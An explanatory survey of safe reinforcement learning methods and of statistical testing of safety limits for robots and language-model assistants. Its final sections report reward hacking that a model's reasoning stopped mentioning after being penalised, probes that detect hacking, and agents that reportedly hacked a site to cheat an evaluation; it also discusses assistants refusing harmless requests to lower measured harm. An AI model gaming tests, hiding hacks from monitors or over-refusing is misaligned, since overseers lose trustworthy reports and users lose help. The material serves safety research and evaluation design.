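In *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robots in Safety Gym to push a box to a goal without touching obstacles. They set the cost limit to 0 per episode, whereas earlier work allowed 25. Each cell below gives the share of episodes in which the robot delivered the box, then the average number of time steps per episode that broke a safety rule. PPO and TRPO used adaptive multipliers. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) limits each update, and the team's own planner searches only for paths that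 avoid the obstacles.

| Robot and task | PPO | TRPO | CPO | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, easier | 0%, 8.3 | 8%, 1.4 | 77%, 5.0 | 84%, 0 |
| Car, easier | 2%, 2.3 | 11%, 3.6 | 83%, 14.4 | 88%, 0 |
| Ant, easier | 0%, 0 | 0%, 0 | 2%, 9.4 | 79%, 0.5 |
| Point, harder | 3%, 4.8 | 2%, 4.7 | 40%, 27.4 | 57%, 0 |
| Car, harder | 1%, 54.0 | 0%, 7.3 | 38%, 41.6 | 58%, 0.3 |

The multiplier methods almost never delivered the box, and in most tasks they still broke the limit. Yang and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. A zero limit also prevents the multiplier from ever falling, because these costs can't be negative and so the measured cost is never below the limit. High costs early in training therefore leave a heavy penalty in place permanently. Box-pushing is hard for these methods anyway, so the zero limit is probably not the whole explanation.

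Multiplier methods are still erratic in recent tests. In *SGPC* (2026), a simulated hopping robot finished with an average cost of 390 under a plain multiplier, 58 under PID control (standard deviation 87), and 0 under the paper's own method. However, the plain multiplier used a different training algorithm from the other two methods.

### Limiting each update

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, try to keep every policy during training within the limit, not just the last one. Each update of CPO has four steps:

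1. Run the current policy and measure its reward and cost.
2. Estimate how a small change in the network's parameters would affect each of them.
3. Among changes that keep the new policy close to the old one and its predicted cost within the limit, pick the one with the highest predicted reward.
4. Check the result on the sampled data, and shorten the step if it fails.

"Close" means an average KL divergence of at most δ, and the policies that satisfy this form the trust region. If no policy in the region appears to meet the limit, the program uses that update only to lower the cost, regardless of the reward.

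CPO also produces a multiplier, but it solves for a new one together with the policy change at every update, so an old violation can't leave the penalty too high.

The prediction in the third step is

J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d.

Here π_k is the current policy, and A_C(s, a) is the extra future cost of taking action a in state s compared with what the current policy would do. The prediction takes actions from the new policy but states from the current one, because the new policy hasn't run yet and has produced no data. If the new policy makes a robot turn right more often at a junction, the robot will spend more time on the right-hand road than the prediction assumes. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), a recent extension, explains that such predictions match the true values and their gradients at the current policy, so they are only first-order approximations.

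Achiam and colleagues bound the resulting error. If the program solves the third step exactly, the new policy's cost is at most

d + √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)²,

where ε is the size of the largest average change in future cost, over all states, from choosing one action with the new policy. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the permitted excess is 140. If each step costs at most 1, no policy can have a total discounted cost above 100, so the bound says nothing. Reducing the excess to 1 would take a δ about 20,000 times smaller, and training would hardly move.

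The real algorithm also solves the third step only approximately. It treats the reward and cost as linear and estimates everything from samples. The developer can leave a margin for error by adding a second cost, such as the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon. In the experiments, this almost cancelled the approximation errors.

Those experiments rewarded simulated robots for running in a circle wider than the safe area, or for collecting apples among bombs. CPO kept the cost close to its limit throughout training. With an ordinary multiplier, a four-legged robot roughly met the limit until about the 350th update, when it learned to run and its cost spiked. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations in the simplest tasks but could greatly reduce the reward.

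Later results are less favourable to CPO. In the zero-limit test, it delivered far more boxes than the multiplier methods, but usually with more violations. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) also describes PPO with a multiplier as better than CPO at meeting constraints. CPO is a reasonable way to keep an average near its limit during training, but even a perfect CPO update would limit only the average.

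### Moving an action to the nearest permitted one

A safety layer checks each action the policy chooses and, if necessary, changes it just enough to keep it within the limits. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) presents a safety layer designed for physical systems such as data-centre cooling, where a temperature must never pass a set level.

Let μ be the action that the policy chose, written as a list of numbers. Suppose the measured quantity after action a will be c + g·a, where c is its present value and g gives its sensitivity to each part of the action. The layer looks for the action that

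minimises ½‖a − μ‖² subject to c + g·a ≤ C.

Entesari and Fazlyab's correction to a training step solves the same kind of problem. As there, an action that breaks the limit moves straight back until it just meets it, so a = μ − λg. Substituting this into c + g·a = C gives

λ = (g·μ + c − C)/‖g‖².

Suppose the policy picks (3, 4) and the two coordinates must sum to at most 5. Then g = (1, 1), c = 0 and C = 5, so λ = (7 − 5)/2 = 1 and the layer outputs (2, 3). The layer would leave the action (1, 2) unchanged, because the formula gives a negative λ, which the layer replaces with zero.

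With several limits, the layer computes a λ for each and corrects only for the largest. This assumes that at most one limit requires a correction at a time. Suppose the second coordinate must also be at most 2.5. That limit has λ = 1.5, so the layer outputs (3, 2.5), which breaks the limit on the sum. Solving for both limits together gives the correct answer, (2.5, 2.5), but takes more computation.

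Dalal and colleagues trained a small neural network to estimate the sensitivities g from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. They then trained agents to steer a ball or a spaceship inside a walled area. With the layer, no agent broke a limit in any of 10 runs on any of the four tasks. Penalising agents near the walls instead left many violations at all six penalty-zone widths tested. The layer also sped up learning, because hitting a wall ended the episode.

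The zero doesn't cover the random episodes used to train the network, some of which could end at a wall. The layer also started correcting 0.05 before the real boundary, in a corridor of width 1, because a moving spaceship can't stop at once.

The safety layer did worse on a harder problem. Yang and colleagues added one to a box-pushing robot after a million random steps of preparation, and it earned less reward and had a higher cost than their planner. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning an accurate cost function. A good average fit also doesn't guarantee a good safety layer. Dalal and colleagues found that repeating one random action through each episode produced data that the network predicted better, but the resulting layer was worse.

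### Removing actions that leave no way back

A safety layer that looks one step ahead can allow an action that makes a later violation unavoidable. A shield also removes those actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second, and 0 to 1 litre flows out per second. Once the valve is opened or closed, it must stay that way for at least three seconds.

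Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, so opening it at 97 litres could raise the level to 103, even though the level would still be safe after one second, at no more than 99. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. It also forbids closing it below 4 litres, because three seconds of outflow could empty the tank.

A program finds these rules by treating the problem as a game against the environment:

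1. Start with every state that breaks no rule.
2. Remove each state where, whatever the agent does, the environment could respond in a way that leads outside the remaining set.
3. Repeat until nothing more drops out.
4. In each remaining state, allow only actions that are certain to lead to another remaining state.

For the tank, the game has 602 states.

The shield needs a model of the world, but the model can be rough. The tank model has no probabilities and doesn't describe how much energy the heater uses, which the agent has to learn. But it must include everything the environment might do. If a burst pipe let in 5 litres per second, the guarantee would no longer hold. If the model is too cautious, the shield blocks harmless actions.

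Such a model is practical to build for a valve or for a software agent with a rule like "never delete a file that has no backup". It is much harder for a chat assistant, because nobody can list everything a reader might do with a paragraph of text.

### Shields that allow a small risk

In many settings every action carries some risk, so a strict shield would block almost everything. A common alternative blocks an action only if it is much riskier than the safest one available. But small risks add up over many steps, so this rule doesn't limit the total risk.

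Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no shield can both guarantee a limit on total risk and allow every policy that meets it. In a version of their example, a robot is equally likely to be sent to room A or room B. Each room has a safe route and a shortcut that always destroys the robot, and at most half of all trips may fail. A robot that takes the shortcut only in room A meets the limit, and so does one that takes it only in room B. A robot that takes it in both always fails. When the robot is in room A, the shield has no information about what it would have done in room B, so it must either block some acceptable robots or let the unacceptable one through.

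The choice then depends on what is assumed about situations the shield doesn't observe. Assuming the worst is safe, but in tests by Heck and colleagues it blocked as much as a strict shield. Assuming the best blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions and gave a weaker guarantee. The researchers also build shields gradually from recorded histories, adding permissions only while the total risk stays within the limit. These shields kept the guarantee and allowed much more, but they can need many histories.

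### A limit that holds in every state

Like shields, reachability methods check whether a violation is still avoidable, but they use the result to train the policy instead of to block actions. A car speeding towards a cliff is in a safe state until it goes over the edge, but it leaves the feasible set much earlier, when braking can no longer save it.

Ganai and colleagues train a network to estimate φ(s), the probability that the policy will ever break a rule after reaching state s. φ(s) is 1 if s already breaks a rule, and otherwise it is the average of φ over the possible next states. For example, if the next step leads to a collision with probability 0.1 and otherwise to a state where φ is 0.2, then φ(s) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28.

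Training then depends on φ*, the value of φ under the safest policy. Let V(s) be the future reward from state s and V_c(s) the future cost. The policy maximises the average of

V(s)·(1 − φ*(s)) − V_c(s)·φ*(s),

subject to V_c(s) = 0 in every starting state from which the agent can stay safe. Where safety is possible, the agent must preserve it and can then pursue reward. Where a violation is certain, it only tries to keep the total cost low. An earlier reachability method minimised the single worst violation, so a car that had already hit a barrier hard gained nothing by avoiding smaller knocks afterwards.

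The method needs no model of the world, but it has no shield to stop a bad action while φ is still inaccurate. The proof covers convergence to a locally optimal policy, and in the experiments the trained agents had few violations or none. If every state carries some risk, φ* may not be exactly zero in any state, in which case the strict requirement applies nowhere.

### What the agent learns from a blocked action

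If a shield replaces a forbidden action and the agent receives the reward for the replacement, the agent has no reason to stop choosing the forbidden one. Alshiekh and colleagues accept this, since the shield makes the choice harmless. But the shield must then stay on after training, and the policy may be dangerous if anyone removes the shield or uses the policy elsewhere.

Safety layers have a related problem, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls action aliasing. If the rule is that coordinates sum to at most 5, the layer changes (3, 4), (4, 5) and (2.5, 3.5) to the same action, (2, 3). All three earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't indicate which was closest to satisfying the rule. This loss of information does more harm when the training gradient passes through the correction than when training treats the correction as part of the environment.

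The developer can subtract a penalty from the reward based on the size of the correction. The layer moves (4, 5) twice as far as (3, 4), so a penalty proportional to the distance would be twice as large. The developer again has to choose a weight, but a poor choice slows learning instead of causing violations. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that even a penalty does not guarantee that the final policy is safe by itself. Some agents learn without a penalty, such as the spaceship in Dalal and colleagues' corridor task, which the layer had to correct less and less often as training went on.

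How the program intervenes also matters. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared three ways of handling unsafe actions: removing them in advance, replacing them, and moving them to the nearest safe action. Replacement performed best on the paper's benchmarks. According to the survey, all these methods require expert knowledge of formal verification, which few machine-learning teams have.

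Strict enforcement doesn't always reduce reward. In the box-pushing tests, the policy picked a nearby target and the planner worked out a safe path to it, so the policy could be used mainly to move the box. On a real robot arm, this method succeeded in 8 of 10 trials, while TRPO with a multiplier succeeded in none. Neither method had any violations. But the planner was slow, taking 0.083 seconds per decision on average, nearly 500 times as long as the other methods. It also needed data on which objects were dangerous and roughly where they were, and it assumed that they didn't move.

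### Choosing among sampled responses

For a language model, the equivalent of checking an action is to check a response before the user sees it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* does this with a method called LARA, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged:

1. Sample several responses to each of a small set of prompts, and score them with a reward model and a cost model.
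2. Find the multiplier λ at which the best policy would just meet the limit on average cost.
3. In use, sample N responses to the user's prompt and return the one with the highest r − λ·c.

The second step is the same calculation that Huang and colleagues used to find a multiplier before training. Raising λ never raises the expected cost, so the program can find the right λ by repeatedly halving an interval.

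The calculation uses the formula for the best policy at a given multiplier λ, which reweights each complete response by exp((r − λ·c)/β). It is therefore exact for whole responses, assuming unlimited samples and correct scores.

Picking the highest-scoring of N responses isn't quite the same policy, though. In the earlier example with three possible responses, the model gave the unsafe full answer half the time, and the calculated multiplier reduced this to the permitted 10%. The full answer then has the lowest score, so it is picked only if all N responses are full answers, which happens 25% of the time with two responses, 12.5% with three and 6.25% with four. Choosing one of the N responses at random, with probability proportional to exp((r − λ·c)/β), would bring the rate closer to 10% as N grew.

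Some methods instead steer the model one token at a time, which makes them approximate even in theory. The correct probability of the next token depends on the average of exp((r − λ·c)/β) over every possible way of finishing the response, which nobody can compute, so these methods score the unfinished text. A model trained to judge complete answers may score unfinished text inaccurately. For example, "Here is how" could begin a recipe for bread or for a poison.

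The experiments used 1,024 test prompts and two models, each with 3 billion parameters. For Llama, the calculated multiplier was 0.6. Choosing among whole responses with that multiplier gave more helpful answers than SafeDPO did, and they were about as harmless, according to learned reward and cost models. With a multiplier of 0 the answers were very harmful, and with 2.0 they were less helpful and only slightly safer. Safe RLHF had the best combination of helpfulness and harmlessness. The token-by-token methods gave less helpful answers than the model without steering. The best of these methods used a network trained to predict the eventual score of an unfinished response.

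GPT-4o-mini, used as a separate judge, gave almost the same ratings for all three multipliers when the method chose among whole responses. The paper argues that this judge's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness both reflect a single impression of quality, since they had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned models. That explains part of the result, but the same judge did rate the best token-by-token method as safer when the multiplier was larger, so the multiplier's effect on whole responses may be smaller than the learned models suggest.

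LARA limits an average, so it can still return a harmful response. A developer who wants a limit on every response could discard any sample that the cost model marks as unsafe, and refuse if none remains. This rule fails when the cost model misses a harmful response, and drawing more samples can make that more likely. Suppose half the responses to a dangerous prompt are harmful and the cost model misses a fifth of those. One sample then has a 10% chance of being a harmful response that passes the check. With 16 samples, the chance that at least one harmful response passes is 81%, if the errors are independent. If harmful responses also score highest for helpfulness, the system will usually return one of them.

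### Adjusting the multiplier after deployment

A multiplier calculated in advance may be wrong if users' prompts differ from those in the calibration set. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, keep updating the multiplier after deployment. Their agent is a network with fixed parameters that adapts to a new task by reading the record of its earlier episodes. They tested the idea on simulated robots and a grid world, not on language models.

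A second output of the network predicts the immediate cost ĉ of each action. The program multiplies the probability of each action by exp(−λ·ĉ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two actions are equally likely and have predicted costs of 1 and 0, setting λ to 1 cuts the probability of the risky action from 50% to 27%, and setting it to 2 cuts it to 12%. After each episode, λ rises if the cost exceeded the budget and falls if it was below.

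The agent with this mechanism had a lower average cost than the same kind of agent without it in all five environments, but also a lower final return in four. The largest drop in return was 18%, for a four-legged robot with a hidden speed limit. That robot exceeded its cost budget in 18% of episodes instead of 36%, but its average excess in those episodes was about 12 instead of 6, so the average excess over all episodes was the same.

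The multiplier accounts for only part of the improvement. With λ fixed at zero, the four-legged robot already had a lower cost than the comparison agent, and turning the multiplier on raised the robot's average cost. The multiplier lowered the cost in the other four environments, and it reduced how often episodes exceeded the budget in all five.

Kwon and colleagues don't guarantee that the agent will stay within its budget. The network predicts only the cost of the next step, so it can miss an action that leads to trouble later, just as a one-step safety layer can. The multiplier also starts at zero in each new deployment and rises only after an episode has gone over budget. This is acceptable if the first few violations do little harm. Otherwise, the developer should start with a cautiously high multiplier and separately check any action that can't be undone.

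## Checking that the standards hold after training

Training logs record how often a policy broke each limit while it was still changing. Before release, the developer has to test the finished policy on prompts or situations not used in training.

The test has to use the exact version that users will get, because a version saved shortly before or after one that passes may fail. In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a policy trained with multipliers repeatedly crossed its limit during training.

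### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a developer tests an assistant on n independent prompts and finds no violations. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. When p is small, the bound is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p. This approximation is called the rule of three. The developer therefore needs about 300 tests without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

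If a developer tests five standards with a 5% chance of error on each, the chance of at least one error could be as high as 25%. Testing each standard at the 1% level keeps that overall chance to at most 5%. Showing that a failure rate is below 0.1% then takes about 4,600 tests without a failure for each standard, since ln 0.01 ≈ −4.6. The same 4,600 responses can be used for all five standards if graders check each response against every standard.

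The 1% level suits a developer who wants to publish five separate claims. A developer who only wants to avoid releasing a bad assistant, and will release it only if all five tests pass, can test each standard at the 5% level, because an assistant that breaks a limit will pass the test for that limit at most 5% of the time. About 3,000 trials per standard, with no violations, are then enough.

A good assistant can easily fail a test that allows no violations. The table shows larger tests that allow a few violations and still establish a violation rate below 0.1% at the 1% significance level.

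| Violations allowed | Tests needed | Chance that an assistant with a true rate of 0.05% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,600 | 10% |
| 2 | 8,400 | 21% |
| 5 | 13,100 | 36% |
| 10 | 20,100 | 57% |

The developer has to choose a row before seeing any results. Testing many versions by the same criterion also weakens the evidence. If 20 saved versions are all just over the limit and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. It is safer to pick a version using one set of prompts and test it on another.

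The prompts also have to be independent. Suppose an assistant always gives a harmful answer to 1% of prompts and never to the rest. If a developer draws 100 prompts and generates 30 answers to each, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 is a dangerous prompt. The 3,000 harmless answers would then seem to show a harmful-answer rate below 0.1%, when the true rate is 1%.

### Testing with an imperfect judge

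Having people read thousands of responses for every candidate is expensive, so developers often use a classifier or another language model as the judge. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adapts the test to a judge that makes mistakes. The developer estimates the judge's error rates on a small set of responses that people have labelled, then converts the limit α on the true failure rate into a limit on the share of responses that the judge flags:

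α′ = f + (r − f)·α.

As before, r is the share of failures caught and f is the share of acceptable responses flagged. If r is 90% and f is 2%, a 1% limit on failures becomes a 2.88% limit on flagged responses.

Because the judge makes mistakes, the test needs more responses. If an assistant's true rate is 0.5%, the test needs about 8,500 responses with this judge to have an 80% chance of showing that the assistant meets the 1% limit, compared with about 2,000 with a perfect judge. For a limit of 0.1%, the method is nearly useless with this judge, because the converted limit is 2.09%, barely above the 2% of responses that would be flagged for a perfectly safe assistant.

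For strict limits, people should read every response that the judge flags. With 2% false alarms, that is only about 100 out of 5,000. Because the judge misses a tenth of the failures, the developer needs about 5,100 responses without a confirmed failure, instead of 4,600. The developer should also check a random sample of unflagged responses to make sure the judge isn't missing more than a tenth of failures.

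### Building the test into training

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* describes a method called HC-RLHF, which refuses to return a model that fails a held-out test. It has four steps:

1. Split the prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. Train the model to maximise reward while keeping a pessimistic estimate of its average cost, c̄ + K·s, at or below the threshold τ. Here c̄ is the measured average, s is the standard deviation of the costs, and K sets the safety margin.
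3. Generate responses to the m test prompts and calculate an upper bound on the average cost, c̄ + t·s/√m, where t comes from Student's t-distribution.
4. Return the model if the bound is at most τ. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

Suppose the threshold is 0, the measured average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 6. For 90% confidence, t is about 1.3. The bound is −0.26 with 1,000 test responses, so the model passes, but it rises to +0.27 with only 100, and the same model fails.

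The guarantee comes from the held-out test and holds however the developer trained the model. The pessimistic estimate in the second step makes the model more likely to pass that test. Training repeatedly checks the model on the same data, so the model can look safer on that data than it is.

That margin can be large. With the paper's recommended settings (a batch of 64 responses and a test set of 4,000), K is about 0.69. If the standard deviation is 6, training has to bring the average cost 4.1 points below the threshold. Nearly all of this margin comes from the small batch, since the test set contributes only 0.04 to K.

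### What the HC-RLHF experiments found

The HC-RLHF paper trained three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. To check the guarantee, it ran the procedure 30 times on the smallest model, using resampled sets of 1,000 prompts and allowing a 10% chance of returning an unsafe model. All 30 models passed the safety test and also met the limit on a large separate dataset.

If the runs were independent, 30 successes would put the failure probability below 9.5% with 95% confidence, just under the promised 10%. However, the resampled sets overlapped, so the runs were not fully independent. Because every model passed, the experiment also doesn't show that the test would catch an unsafe one.

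The team then tried stricter thresholds on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with one training run for each. Safe RLHF met thresholds of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five.

GPT-4 also compared answers to 100 new prompts, and rated HC-RLHF's answer more helpful in 55% of cases and less helpful in 30%, and less harmful in 46% and more harmful in 29%. With 100 prompts, chance alone might produce a lead on harmlessness about this large. Some of the improvement may also come just from aiming below the threshold. Comparing HC-RLHF with a Safe RLHF model trained to a stricter threshold would help settle this.

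### What the guarantee leaves out

HC-RLHF certifies the average score from a learned cost model. It doesn't limit how bad the worst responses can be, which would require one of the tail measures, and it can't correct the cost model's errors.

The HC-RLHF team trained their cost model only on comparisons, without the safety labels that Dai and colleagues used to set the zero point. Certifying that the average cost is below 0 therefore gives little information about how many answers are harmful.

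The printed algorithm also compares the bound with 0, whatever the threshold is. With a threshold of −4, it would accept a model whose upper bound is −1. Subtracting the threshold from each cost before the test fixes this.

The bound in the third step assumes that average costs follow a normal distribution, which is a poor approximation when violations are rare. Suppose the cost is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and 1,000 test responses contain no violations. The standard deviation is then 0, so the formula gives an upper bound of 0, as if violations were impossible. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3%. The paper also offers Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any bounded cost but gives a much looser bound of 3.9%. For yes-or-no costs, the exact calculation behind the rule of three is the best choice.

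The theory counts "No Solution Found" as a safe result, but the developer still has to decide whether to keep the old model, collect more data or relax the threshold. The old model may be less safe than the rejected one.

### Limits that hold only on familiar prompts

The guarantee also assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as in the test set. Suppose an assistant gives harmful answers to 0.01% of ordinary prompts and 5% of prompts designed to trick it. If the trick prompts make up 1% of the test set, the overall rate is 0.06%, which meets a limit of 0.1%. If they later make up 10% of what users send, the rate rises to 0.51%, although the assistant hasn't changed.

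To look for this problem, the developer can leave whole categories of prompts out of training, such as one language or one type of tool, and test on those. It also helps to test in harder conditions, like the synthetic scenes in which Girgis and colleagues' driving model left the drivable area more often. After release, the developer should repeat the test on a random sample of real prompts, because the mix of prompts will keep changing.

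Test cases that seem new may come from the training set. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trained simulated cars using PPO and an adaptive multiplier, with and without extra signals from a model that compares images with text. They set aside 50 random seeds, the numbers that select a scenario, for tests in the MetaDrive driving simulator. But the software maps every seed to one of the 10,000 training scenarios, so the results cover only roads from the training set.

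### Low cost because nothing happens

An assistant can meet a limit on harm by refusing harmless requests. To measure this, the developer needs a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, since these tend to trigger needless refusals. The developer also needs a random sample of ordinary prompts to estimate how often users will encounter such refusals.

On XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the refusal rate is about 9% to 17% for SafeDPO and 2% to 6% for Safe RLHF, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But 250 prompts are too few to confirm that an assistant refuses at most 1% of harmless prompts, because even one that refused none of the 250 would have an upper bound of 1.2% on its refusal rate.

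Robots can avoid cost by doing very little, much as a chatbot can by refusing requests. In the MetaDrive setting with the most traffic, 28.6% of episodes with Tetteh and Fleming's full method had no cost and very little reward, compared with 5.2% for the plain multiplier method. The full method's lower cost may be partly due to its cars driving less.

The problem is clearer in their race-track task, where no car completed any of the route's seven stages in 1,000 test episodes. Across six groups of trained cars, the correlation between average cost and distance driven was 0.98, so a low cost mostly meant that the car had hardly moved.

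An assistant can lower its rate of harm per request by answering fewer requests. Dividing harm by useful activity, such as the number of answers given, can reveal this. Suppose one assistant answers 90% of requests and gives harmful answers to 1% of all requests, while another answers 50% and gives harmful answers to 0.8%. The second has the lower rate per request, but 1.6% of its answers are harmful, compared with about 1.1% for the first.

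### A good average with one failing group

Suppose 5% of an assistant's users write in a language that its safety training hardly covered, and 10% of the answers they get are harmful. If nobody else gets a harmful answer, the overall rate is 0.5%, so the assistant meets a 1% limit.

Tetteh and Fleming's results contain a real example, with road types instead of user groups. The table gives the share of episodes whose cost was more than four times the limit. The last row pools all the episodes.

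| Setting | Episodes per method | Plain multiplier | With image signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 150 | 14.0% | 32.7% |
| Medium | 250 | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| Hard | 500 | 31.6% | 19.4% |
| All | 900 | 27.1% | 24.0% |

The pooled rate fell by 3 percentage points, although the rate more than doubled on the easy roads and rose slightly on the medium ones. The pooled rate improved because more than half the test episodes took place on the hard roads, where the rate fell. The exact size of the increase on easy roads is uncertain because it comes from only three training runs per method.

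The developer has to set a limit for each group and test each group separately to find such failures. Confirming a 1% limit takes 300 tests without a failure in each group, or 6,000 for 20 groups. A random sample would also need about 6,000 prompts to include 300 from a group that sends 5% of them, so sampling small groups deliberately takes fewer prompts.

Many published breakdowns use far too few prompts to check a minimum standard in each category. The HC-RLHF team compared their model with Safe RLHF in eight categories of harm and did at least as well in every one. But their percentages imply a total of 83 prompts, or about ten per category. Ten harmless answers out of ten show only, with 95% confidence, that the rate of harmful answers is below 26%.

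### When the improvement has another cause

A developer who adds a safety component and then measures fewer violations may wrongly credit the component. If something else reduced the violations, the improvement may disappear in conditions where that cause is absent.

Tetteh and Fleming designed their method to signal danger before a collision. During training, the CLIP model scored how well each image matched descriptions such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". The average score for dangerous descriptions went into the multiplier update, and the score for safe descriptions earned a bonus reward. On the hard roads, the share of very costly episodes fell from 31.6% to 19.4%.

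The warning signal did not cause that fall through the multiplier. With the settings used on the race track, the signal was equivalent to tightening the cost limit from 25 to 24.999. Across 189 training runs, it never changed whether the multiplier should go up or down. When Tetteh and Fleming recalculated the updates without it, the multiplier changed by less than 0.0004. Averaging the scores over a whole round of training also removed any information about when danger was near, so even a perfect warning signal would not have helped.

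The scores also didn't predict collisions on the race track, where they were lower on average just before contact than at other times. Tetteh and Fleming didn't measure this on the hard roads, so the cause of the improvement there is still unknown. The bonus reward and less active driving are both possible causes.

Chance may also account for part of the improvement of 12.2 percentage points. When Tetteh and Fleming trained the same configuration again, the rate on the hard roads differed by 8.2 points between the two sets of runs.

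The choice of comparison can reverse a result. On the race track, 8.0% of episodes with one version of the method were very costly. This version looked safer than a plain multiplier method with different training settings (18.3%), but more dangerous than one with matching settings (2.5%). To credit a component with an improvement, the developer should therefore remove only that component and repeat both versions enough times to see how much they vary by chance.

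### When the measure improves and the behaviour doesn't

A policy can also raise its score without behaving better. Late in training, one group of race cars had an average return of 31.8, which included a bonus for images that matched safe descriptions. In testing, the return without the bonus was 0.06. The cars were collecting the bonus while making almost no progress.

A classifier may approve language model answers that people would not. The usual check is to have people grade a random sample of the approved answers without knowing which model wrote them. If a random sample of 600 approved answers contains no violations, the violation rate among all approved answers is below 0.5% with 95% confidence. People should grade helpfulness too, since GPT-4 and human annotators disagreed about it in the SafeDPO study.

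A training accident at Google shows how much a measure of a behaviour can differ from the behaviour itself. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives it as an example of why the company doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The accident involved reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

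Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the model's reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of its solutions that are associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that its reasoning didn't mention | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, the number that the reasoning didn't mention roughly quadrupled.

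There is good evidence that penalizing the model's reasoning made it stop mentioning hacking there. In a comparable run without the penalty, these mentions stayed roughly constant. That comparison covers only what the model wrote, so it doesn't show that the penalty also caused the rise in hacking.

### Would a constraint have worked better?

Replacing the penalty with a constraint on the same words would probably not have solved the problem. Suppose a hack earns 1 point and an honest attempt earns 0.4 on average. With a multiplier of λ on mentions of hacking, the choices are worth:

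- 1 − λ for a hack that the reasoning mentions;
- 1 for a hack that it doesn't mention;
- 0.4 for an honest attempt.

For any λ above 0, the silent hack has the highest value. Raising λ makes open hacking less attractive but never makes an honest attempt better than a silent hack. The same is true of a fixed penalty.

A constraint with a loose limit does have one advantage over a fixed penalty, in that it might leave some open mentions for a monitor to find. The constraint's multiplier falls once the policy meets the limit, whereas a fixed penalty would keep discouraging mentions. A limit of zero mentions would remove this advantage.

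A constraint could also falsely reassure the developer. In Google's run, a constraint limiting hacking-related words to half their starting frequency would have been met, and the developer would have seen its multiplier fall while the signs of hacking in the solutions increased.

Constraining the hacking itself would be better. For a coding task, the developer could run each solution on hidden tests and limit how often solutions pass the visible tests but fail the hidden ones. An accidental bug can cause the same result, so people should check a sample of these cases. If the training score never depends on the reasoning, the reasoning remains useful as separate evidence.

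Developers can also monitor a model's internal activity. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear signal in models' internal activity when they reward hack. The company built probes, small classifiers that read this activity, to detect hacking as it happens. A probe could catch a hack that the written reasoning leaves out. But if a developer trained the model to keep the probe's score low, the model might learn to hack without triggering the probe, so the probe should stay out of the training score too.

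Agents with access to computers may also interfere with the test. According to Goodfire, in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. A test record with no violations is evidence that an agent meets the standards only if the agent couldn't reach the test cases or the grading program.
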